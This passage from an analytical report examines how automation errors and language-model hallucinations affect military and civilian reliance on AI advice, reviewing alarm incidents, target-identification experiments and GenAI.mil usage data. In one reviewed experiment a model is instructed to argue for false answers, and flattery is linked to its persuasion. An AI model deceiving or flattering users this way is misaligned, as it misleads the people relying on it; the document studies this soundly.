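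Petrov's distrust partly reflected his judgment of the machine's accuracy, but the stakes also required it. If a needless nuclear strike does 99 times as much harm as a justified one does good, acting on the alert makes sense only if it is at least 99% likely to be true. On Sheffield, the least disruptive response was to go without satellite communications for a minute, so even an alert that was very probably false could have justified that response. The same degree of skepticism toward the same alarm can therefore be sensible for one response and reckless for another. Petrov's account comes mostly from interviews he gave years later, and he admitted that he had been far from certain at the time.

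### The alarms nobody investigates

All of these cases are famous because of how they ended or nearly ended, so they don't show how often crews are wrong to dismiss an alarm. Suppose that a fleet's crews dismiss 2,000 radar contacts as spurious during a campaign and are right about all but one, which is an attack that sinks a ship. A board of inquiry examines that one mistake but not the 1,999 correct dismissals, most of which nobody wrote down.

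Accident reports alone cannot establish whether ignoring alarms causes accidents, because they do not show how often crews ignore alarms when no accident follows. If crews had dismissed an alarm shortly before 80% of accidents, but also during 80% of comparable periods without an accident, the figures would be no evidence that dismissal raised the risk.

Accident reports also omit cases in which a crew responded to an alarm and no accident followed. A crew that answers an alarm, changes course and avoids a collision may leave only a line in a log. A crew that goes to action stations for a false contact loses sleep and perhaps does worse the next day. Neither is likely to lead to a public report, so accident reports make dismissing alarms look more dangerous than it is and make constant vigilance appear to have no drawbacks.

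It is also hard to judge how much a silenced alarm mattered when an accident had many causes. When the attack on Stark began, the automatic tracking for the air-search radar was out of order and the weapons control position was vacant. The technician who operated the ship's close-in defensive gun had gone to the toilet at 20:50 without telling the officer in charge, and the captain was in his cabin. Correcting any one of these problems, or restoring the silenced alarm, might not have saved the ship, and investigators cannot rerun the attack to find out.

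Investigators also know the outcome, so a contact that looked like the previous twenty at the time looks like an obvious warning once a missile has hit the ship. Witnesses know it too, and they have careers and reputations to protect. Stark's captain and three other officers declined, on their lawyers' advice, to make statements to the House committee's staff. The Navy's investigators did hear their testimony, but censors have blacked out nearly all of the investigators' opinions.

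Comparing ships within each case avoids some of the problems. Glasgow and Coventry had operated in the same waters as Sheffield, amid the same spurious contacts, and Coontz had faced the same kind of Iraqi flights as Stark. Because the crews being compared had broadly similar experience of warnings, that experience can't fully explain why some responded and others didn't. Part of the difference must come from what each crew could detect for itself, what intelligence had led it to expect and how its officers ran the watch, but four or five ships are too few to estimate how much.

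## Experiments on advice in military target identification

Experimenters can show hundreds of people the same target and vary the advice that comes with it, which investigators of a real attack can't do. These experiments resemble a staff officer's use of a language model more closely than alarm studies do, because participants receive a judgment they can accept or reject. The results depend heavily on when the advice arrives and on what counts as rejecting it.

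### The camouflaged soldier

In their report for the Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet and colleagues describe two sets of experiments that used about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, and about half showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. Students had to say whether a soldier was there. They also got the result from a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a program that scanned each picture for signs of a human being.

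In the first set, the students saw the detector's result before they answered. Depending on the group, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students made errors on 27% of the slides that the detector got wrong and on 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues count the first kind as misuse and the second as disuse, so they conclude that misuse was more likely. The detector's accuracy did not change this pattern.

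People can be more likely to follow a piece of bad advice than to reject a piece of good advice, and still make more errors by rejecting good advice, because an accurate aid gives much more good advice than bad. A detector that is right 90% of the time gets 20 of 200 slides wrong. At the average error rates, a student would make about 5 errors on those 20 slides and about 23 on the other 180, so most of the errors would be disuse. With the 60% detector, the student would make about 22 errors on the slides it got wrong and 16 on those it got right.

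In the second set of experiments, the students saw the detector's answer only after they had given their own and rated their confidence. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The experimenters then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and let each student choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's. Even among students who had learned that the detector made far fewer errors than they did, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and others, 67% did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

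This cost the students little. Someone who got 80% of the slides right and had a detector that got 90% right would have given up about 50 cents on average. Their written reasons also suggest that distrust was only part of the explanation. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others thought it fairer to be paid for their own work, a reason more common when the aid was another person (44%) than when it was a machine (17%).

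Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal from misuse to disuse to the timing of the advice. People who receive advice first can rely on it instead of searching for themselves, but those who receive it later have already made a decision. This is plausible, but the two sets of experiments also measured different things. In the first, the researchers counted answers slide by slide, and in the second, they asked for one choice about payment. A student could follow the detector on many slides and still prefer to be paid for their own answers.

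If timing matters, how an officer uses a language model could affect which mistake is more likely. An officer who asks for a first draft sees the model's version before forming a view, and so risks accepting too much of it. One who writes the brief and then asks the model to criticize it may reject too much of the criticism.

### Seeing the aid make mistakes

Before starting, the students predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors in 200 slides (93% accuracy) and that a human aid would make about 46. People with such high expectations of an automated aid will probably be disappointed by one that is good but less accurate than that.

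In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies with students at Cameron University, using the same kind of slides. The students considered the detector trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions. Among experiments on military advice, this result is the closest to a cry-wolf effect.

Students who received an explanation of why the detector might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the extra trust. The explanation therefore made them more willing to use the aid but no better at judging when to use it. Similarly, an officer who learns why language models invent citations might become more forgiving of the model's errors in general, including invented citations.

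Telling people how reliable an aid is may help them use it better. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 people identified targets in a simulation with an aid that recognized friendly soldiers by their transponders. If the aid received no reply, it reported "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with broken equipment. Half of the participants were told how reliable the aid was, and they adjusted their decisions to its reliability more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves.

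Students in the first set of Fort Sill experiments also knew how accurate their aid was, yet this did not affect their reliance. One possible reason is that each student worked with a single level of accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' participants worked with more than one and could compare them. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest another reason, that their students heard the figure early on and were not reminded of it during the task.

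### West Point cadets and civilians

In the largest recent experiments on military advice, participants identify aircraft instead of soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) developed the task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* and gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. This over-reliance leveled off among those with the most experience.

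Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The first five were easier, with enough of the aircraft visible to work out the right answer. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The experimenters described the adviser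 as either extensively tested or still being tested.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues treat following wrong advice as automation bias and not following correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not take correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
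| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials only (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the denominators include trials in which the advice was right. The last row avoids this problem and adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, experience with it and accuracy in the practice rounds. Its margins of error are fairly wide (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians) but do not overlap.

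It is less clear why the cadets did better. They scored higher on knowledge and experience of AI, and their courses include training in its use. However, neither this background nor accuracy in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability, so the analysis may have missed some of the effect of ability. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and may have made less effort.

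The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims more than the experiment can show, because nobody randomly assigned cadets to receive training or go without it. In the article, Horowitz said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### When keeping an answer counts as aversion

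The 44.4% and 45.1% are much weaker evidence than the figures for wrong advice. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct, with four conditions for correct advice, four for incorrect advice and one for none, so about half of the advice was wrong. A participant who never looked at the advice would have followed wrong advice in 0% of trials and failed to take correct advice in about 50%. By the paper's measures, this person would have no automation bias and a great deal of algorithm aversion, despite having no opinion of the AI.

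Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But people need a reason to change their first answer, not to keep it, so the comparison is biased toward that conclusion.

The count of aversion may also include people who agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560. Both figures are close to those in the table, 516 and 1,592, although only about half of the trials with AI advice should have involved a contradiction. The 229 cases of aversion among cadets therefore probably include many in which a cadet gave the right answer, saw that the AI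 agreed and kept it.

This could hide a large difference between the groups, even though their scores for aversion are almost the same. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, about 200 of the roughly 258 correct recommendations to cadets would have matched the first answer, and the cadets could have rejected at most about 60 (23%). The civilians could have rejected at most about 380 of roughly 796 (48%). These limits are rough, since the time pressure probably made first answers worse than in practice.

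Even a participant who kept a wrong answer despite correct advice may not have distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Someone who has just judged an aircraft's tail to be an enemy's may hold to that judgment no matter who disagrees. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people more confident in their own ability would be less influenced by any adviser.

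Comparing AI advice with the human analyst's advice helps test for algorithm aversion, because people who distrust algorithms in particular should change their answers less often for an AI than for a person. The cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the civilians changed 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were in the opposite direction from what algorithm aversion would produce. Most of what is labelled aversion in the experiment therefore seems to be a reluctance to change one's mind.

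The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told that it was still undergoing testing. The civilians changed nearly the same share in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4% respectively.

An officer's record of accepting or rejecting a language model's suggestions would have the same weakness as doctors' override rates, because it would not separate suggestions the officer distrusted from those that were unnecessary or unread. The aircraft experiment can't show disuse either, because advice that is right half the time on a two-way choice contains no information, so the best policy was to ignore it. The participants could not have known that, particularly when the experimenters had told them the AI was well tested.

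### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In an experiment on Israeli military personnel, participants preferred human advice, unlike the cadets. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 participants that used a close replica of a decision-support system the military uses to select targets. Shereshevsky (2026), who carried out this work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarizes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was especially large for strikes that would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

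Comparing the two sources avoids the main weakness of the aircraft experiment. A cautious person may approve few strikes whichever source recommends them, but general caution should affect both groups equally, so a difference between the groups is better evidence that people object to the algorithm. However, the difference could be statistically significant without being large. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources, a gap of six or seven percentage points in approvals would be enough.

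Aversion could be stronger at high collateral damage even if people trusted the system just as much in those cases. As with alerts, the more harm a mistake would do, the surer a person should be before acting. Suppose that an officer considers human intelligence 90% reliable and the system 80% reliable. If a mistaken strike does as much harm as a justified one does good, the cutoff for approval is 50%, and the officer approves strikes from both sources. If a mistaken strike does six times as much harm as a justified one does good, the cutoff is about 86%, and the officer approves only the strike based on human intelligence, while still considering the system 80% reliable.

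Dzindolet and colleagues had predicted something similar in 2001. They argued that people make more effort themselves when failure has grave consequences, so in combat disuse could be a bigger problem than misuse. They also mentioned interviews with Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. But the Israeli participants could not try to outperform the system by identifying the target themselves. They could only approve the strike or withhold approval, and the experiment does not establish which was right. Reluctance to approve a strike that might kill many civilians may be good judgment, so the result shows a preference for human sources but not disuse.

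More information about the target reduced the preference. According to Shereshevsky, it eliminated the gap between the two sources, but the paper's abstract states only that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. These features showed participants the evidence behind a particular recommendation, which gave them something to judge besides its source. The explanation in the Fort Sill studies instead told students why the detector might be wrong in general. It would still be useful to know whether participants who saw the evidence became better at rejecting bad targets, because a higher approval rate alone could mean that the extra detail was merely persuasive.

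Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias. This seems to conflict with press accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support*, the blog post in which Schneier (2026) shared the abstract, pointed out that Shereshevsky's paper mentions reports of operators approving Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect, and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

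The experiment and the press accounts could both be right. The experiment compared approval of AI recommendations with approval of human ones, and that comparison would not reveal whether a headquarters approved nearly everything from either source. Survey participants also would not face a commander who expected a certain number of targets by morning.

### Distrust before any error

The Israeli result doesn't support the prediction about language models, although it roughly matches it: military professionals were reluctant to follow an AI system in a task with lethal consequences. The experiment did not vary how often the system had been wrong, so it can't show a cry-wolf effect. Some participants may have heard about mistakes by real targeting systems, and others may have objected to a machine's involvement in killing however accurate it was. More accurate software might reassure those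 worried about mistakes but would do little for those who objected to the machine's involvement.

The aircraft experiment can't fill this gap. Its adviser changed from round to round between AI and human, and between well tested and still being tested, so participants had little chance to gain experience with any one adviser. A cadet who caught the AI giving wrong advice might have trusted it less in the next round, but the analysis of who followed wrong advice did not include errors a person had already seen.

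Participants in the 2003 studies saw an aid's errors and came to distrust it. But they were students, and the aid was a detector that could report only "present" or "absent". A student who rejected its answer had nothing left to use. A language model's output contains many separate claims, so an officer can discard an invented citation and keep the rest of the page. Hallucinations may therefore cause less disuse than a detector's errors do, provided that officers can tell which parts of the output to discard.

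None of the recent military experiments varied how many hallucinations people encountered. In a direct test, experimenters would randomly assign staff officers to versions of a language model that invented a citation in none, a few or many of their drafts over several weeks. They would have to confirm that the officers noticed the invented citations, then give everyone the same accurate version and record who still chose to use it. To tell disuse from a sensible choice not to use the model, they would also need to measure how well the officers worked without it.

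## Experiments and surveys on wrong advice from algorithms and language models

Researchers have run parts of that test on civilians, students and some cadets. In the experiments, people saw an adviser make mistakes and then decided whether to follow it again. In the surveys, users described how hallucinations had affected their trust. People adjusted to an adviser's accuracy mainly when someone told them the right answers, and many who came to trust a model less kept using it.

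### Giving up a forecaster that is usually better

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. They also found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. This fits the aircraft experiment, in which cadets and civilians seldom changed their first answers, regardless of who or what advised them.

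Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played the role of an admissions officer and predicted business students' percentile ranks in their class. Some participants first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model and the true results. Others made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, and the remaining groups did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

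Participants who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often. This also happened when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, participants who saw both the model's and a person's predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing a person's errors did not significantly reduce how often participants chose the person.

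This is disuse in the strict sense, because every group would have earned more on average by choosing the model. But in the admissions task the model was only slightly better than the participants. In the first study, its predictions came within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for participants, so choosing it raised average earnings by about 40 cents over ten predictions. Participants had seen it miss by more than five percentiles most of the time. They also had to choose one source for all ten predictions.

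### Conversations with a model that is always wrong

Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after every prediction, but people who ask a language model a question usually have to check the answer themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that show how much this difference matters.

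Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

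| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback on answers | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, model advises | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
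| 4: participant sure, person advises | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 psychology students. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an adviser with a perfect record much more often than one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. A model that had been wrong four times in a row still changed the minds of 89% of these students.

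Because these two experiments took place at different times, the students in one might have been more trusting. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder, since the fifth question was one that each student had answered correctly and with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer for a model that had always been right, and 21% did so for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively. The ten-point gap without feedback could easily be chance among 97 students, so it does not mean that students preferred the worse model.

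None of these results is an example of disuse. In the fifth conversation of the third experiment, the model's advice was always wrong, so everyone who followed it made a mistake, and the model's good record made students easier to mislead. The drop from 67% to 21% shows that people can learn to ignore a bad adviser, but not whether they would also ignore one that is right nine times in ten.

Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the model's answer. Far fewer of them switched, but the source's record affected them in much the same way. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Jones and colleagues think that people may simply learn whether a source is a useful clue, and that conversation makes a source more persuasive without making people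 better at judging it.

### Distrust that depends on the question

In the first experiment, the always-wrong model persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, as the evidence against it accumulated. It then persuaded 61% in the fifth, when the student was unsure about the question. These students rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. An officer who has caught a model in several errors might similarly ignore it on familiar subjects but still follow it on unfamiliar ones, where its errors are hardest to spot.

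Students who received no feedback still resisted many false claims. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But students who had heard only false arguments were no warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer but needed outside confirmation to conclude that the model was unreliable. If so, an officer who deletes a citation because it looks odd may learn much less about the model than one who searches for the cited manual and finds that it doesn't exist.

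Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade. Students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Of the model's tactics, flattery was the most strongly associated with success, but the researchers did not vary it at random, so they can't say that it was the cause.

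### Language models and people as advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The researchers did not tell them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the model guessed correctly. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

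A mixed record hurt the model much more than it hurt the human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after being right half of the time, while the human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. This resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues found, that people are quicker to abandon an algorithm than a person. But the human advisers often argued for answers they didn't understand, so their poor explanations may also have canceled the benefit of having been right. Even with a mixed record, the model was about as persuasive as a person with a perfect one. People also had good reason to trust the model less after a mixed record, since its advice was as uninformative as the advice in the aircraft experiment.

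Five short conversations in one sitting are enough for an adviser to build a track record, but too few to show whether reliance keeps falling, levels off or recovers over months of use. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, which may have made them less careful. The wrong advice was also meant to mislead them, whereas a hallucination is accidental and may be easier to notice because the model isn't generating arguments to defend it. As in the alarm experiments, participants could not stop using the adviser.

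### Hallucinations in front of West Point cadets

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin used errors much more like those of a real chatbot. Of their 196 participants, 125 were cadets at West Point and 71 were students at Clemson University. Everyone took a quiz of 30 difficult multiple-choice questions, and 120 participants had help from a simulated chatbot. It gave a correct explanation for 21 questions and a fluent, invented one for the other nine. For example, it attributed the design of Hearst Castle in California to an obscure Italian immigrant named Giancarlo Fabbroni, who never existed. After each question, participants saw whether their own answer was right.

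Participants without the chatbot got 39% of the questions right, and those with it got 68% or 69%, depending on whether its tone was neutral or polite. Someone who accepted every answer it gave would have scored 70%, so distrust barely lowered participants' scores, even though they had immediate evidence of the chatbot's errors.

Participants also caught few of the hallucinations. The paper reports that they chose the hallucinated answer on 25% of trials with the neutral chatbot and 20% with the polite one. These figures are consistent with the quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions, which would mean participants accepted roughly 83% and 67% of the nine hallucinations. Someone who couldn't check the answers was still right to keep following the chatbot, because it was correct 70% of the time and they would have been correct 39% of the time alone.

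The cadets trusted the chatbot less than the civilian students did, by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. But they were not significantly better at telling its hallucinations from its correct answers, or significantly more cautious about accepting what it wrote. They too had to consult the chatbot on every question.

### Whose reputation suffers

A commander who reads a brief usually has no contact with the model that drafted it, and judges the officer who sent it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied people in a similar position. In their simulation, 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the adviser at first did not notice that one course was invalid. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant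 to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant.

Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who had seen an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. The AI assistant gained no trust by catching the error, and its involvement did not significantly reduce the damage to the adviser's reputation. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect about 73% to 80% of the time, so it could have missed a small one. The assistant was also never wrong, and each participant saw only one interaction.

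The situation is reversed when an officer passes on a hallucination, because the AI makes the error and the officer fails to catch it. If commanders also blame the person they deal with in that case, the officer is held fully responsible for the model's mistake. Some officers might then avoid the model even if they consider it accurate, and others might check its work more carefully. Kim and colleagues tested neither response.

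### What users report

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Five had never used a language model. The other 187 answered mainly open-ended questions about their experience with ChatGPT, and 68% of them said they had noticed hallucinations. 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

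Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations did not cause a general loss of trust. That is a generous reading, because about half of the respondents reported at least some loss. The 49% whose trust was unchanged may also include many of the 32% who had noticed no hallucinations or weren't sure. If it includes all of them, about three quarters of the respondents who had noticed a hallucination lost some trust. However, the survey itself caused some of the reported loss, since it contained an example of a hallucination and at least two respondents apparently lost trust when they read it.

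Far fewer people described using ChatGPT less. Two respondents said they had cut back on it as a supporting tool, and some others had returned to search engines for facts. One wrote that hallucinations had made them a bit suspicious, "but I still don't use ChatGPT any less". Others adjusted their trust to the task. One respondent trusted it completely when an error wouldn't matter and 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. This is close to what Lee and See call calibrated trust, if the percentages are about right.

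The two people who cut back don't show how common disuse is. No question was compulsory, so others may have cut back without mentioning it. About 79% of the respondents used language models at least weekly, and people who had already given up on ChatGPT had less reason to answer a survey about it. The answers about checking are also doubtful, because some of the 38% who claimed to verify everything also admitted accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it.

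Professionals whose work depends on evidence may be less forgiving of errors. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 42 designers of apps and websites tried out generative AI tools in workshops. The designers, particularly the more experienced ones, named hallucinations and the lack of sources as the most serious obstacle to using the tools at work. But they said this after only a few hours of practice, and the researchers did not record whether they used the tools afterward.

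In the *PaperTrail* experiment (2026), 26 people used a language model to answer questions about research papers, with and without an interface that matched each of the model's claims to the evidence for it. The interface lowered their trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. Time pressure may be part of the reason, since several participants edited the model's answers very little. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest change.

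### Over days and weeks

Studies that follow the same users over time find no steady loss of trust. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students learned to program with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. More of them reported a rise in trust right after first using it, and more reported a fall after extended use. But after extended use they also agreed more strongly that its output was as good as a highly competent person's. They may have learned more about both its strengths and its faults, which a single trust score would not show.

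*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed users three times. They considered AI more reliable each time, but their confidence in how it handled their data declined. The models probably improved between surveys, so the higher reliability ratings may reflect better software rather than forgotten errors.

An aid can also gain trust while often being wrong. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their daily earnings. The tool was not a language model. The drivers felt that their earnings roughly matched the estimate only 49% of the time, but their trust generally rose each day. Drivers also dropped out at different rates depending on how the tool presented its estimates. If those who distrusted the tool dropped out first, average trust would have risen even if no individual driver came to trust it more.

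Very little of this evidence concerns recovery after an error. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Han and Ko (2025) in which a conspicuous error sharply reduced trust in AI advice and later corrections partly restored it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) examined a chatbot that corrected its own mistake, but each participant talked to it once and saw one correction. It is unknown whether self-correction still protects a chatbot's credibility after repeated mistakes.

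The experiments and surveys suggest that people who find out for certain that a model was wrong tend to trust it less and accept less of its advice, especially on questions they can answer themselves. They do not show that people generally abandon the model. The clearest disuse occurred when Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between a model and a human forecaster and keep to that choice. When people could decide case by case, they mostly kept taking the advice, including much of the advice that was wrong. None of these researchers recorded whether people who had caught a hallucination opened the program less often a month later, which is what a headquarters would most need to know.

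## Service members' use of language models

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. Officials often announce how many people have used it, but they do not seem to have published anything about who stopped or why. The Pentagon could probably find out from its own logs whether users return after catching an error.

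### The growth of GenAI.mil

Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too. But Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. In late August, a federal judge ruled that declaration illegal. Because Claude was not added to the portal, its test results are a poor guide to the errors that the portal's users have seen.

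All three models on the portal are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon recommends ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Early users told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues used the portal for award packages, emails, performance reviews and orders (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*). In June, Pentagon officials boasted of using AI to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A hallucination in most of these documents would cause embarrassment or extra work rather than deaths, so users have less reason to check for one.

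The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put it at 80,000 in December and 1.5 million by mid-June (DefenseScoop, 2026). It was almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026). In late September, the department's top AI officer announced more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026).

Some of these figures conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in the same week of September another senior official, James Mazol, said 1.7 million people had used the portal and about 500,000 used it nearly every day. Mazol may have been quoting the July total. The starting figure is also doubtful, because the Air Force's earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, had attracted 700,000 users before it closed in December, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official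 AI Tool Set*. Unless the 80,000 were only the regular users, much of the growth must have come from people moving from one chatbot to another.

Michael also said in June that the 1.5 million were using AI "every day". Three weeks earlier, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) had reported 1.3 million users and a little over 57 million prompts since the launch. That is about 44 prompts per user, or fewer than two a week. It is also about half a million prompts per working day, so the portal averaged at most about half a million daily users. The average includes the early months, when fewer people had joined, but it is much closer to Mazol's figure than to Michael's.

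### What user counts leave out

The figure of 1.7 million counts everyone who has ever used the portal, so it can't fall when people stop using it. It would still include someone who logged in once in December, found that the model had made up a regulation and never returned.

A weekly count is more informative, because it would fall if many people left and nobody replaced them. Officials put the department's workforce at 3 to 3.5 million, so 2 million users in one week means that at most 33% to 43% of the workforce did not use the portal that week, including people who had never tried it. That is good evidence against mass abandonment. But new users can offset many departures. If 300,000 people stopped using the portal over the summer because of bad answers and 600,000 joined when ChatGPT was added, the weekly count would still rise by 300,000.

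Disuse can also occur among people who log in every day. An officer may use the portal to shorten emails but no longer ask it for briefs, or may ask for a brief, doubt the result and write one without the model. Distrust could even increase the number of prompts, if users repeat a question to see whether the answer changes.

Some people also use the portal because their superiors expect it, so their logins are very weak evidence that they trust it. On launch day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole department that he expected every member "to login, learn it" and make it part of their daily work. A message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on members' screens.

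A fall in use would be just as hard to interpret. NIPRGPT lost all its users in December because the Air Force shut it down. The Brookings Institution, a research organization cited in Fortune (2026), blames slow adoption across the federal workforce on staff shortages, a risk-averse culture and funding problems as well as low public trust. To detect disuse, the department would need to know how many of January's users were still active in June, which tasks they had stopped doing with the model, and whether they had noticed errors in those tasks.

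### Narrower use by an Airman and a headquarters

*From Hype to Reality* (Lynch and Niss, 2026) is the most detailed public record of a service member's changing trust in language models, but it covers only one person, its co-author Joshua Lynch, an Air Force cadet. For three months, Lynch used language models as everyday assistants and to build a tactical application. Laura Niss, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, monitored how his perception of the models changed.

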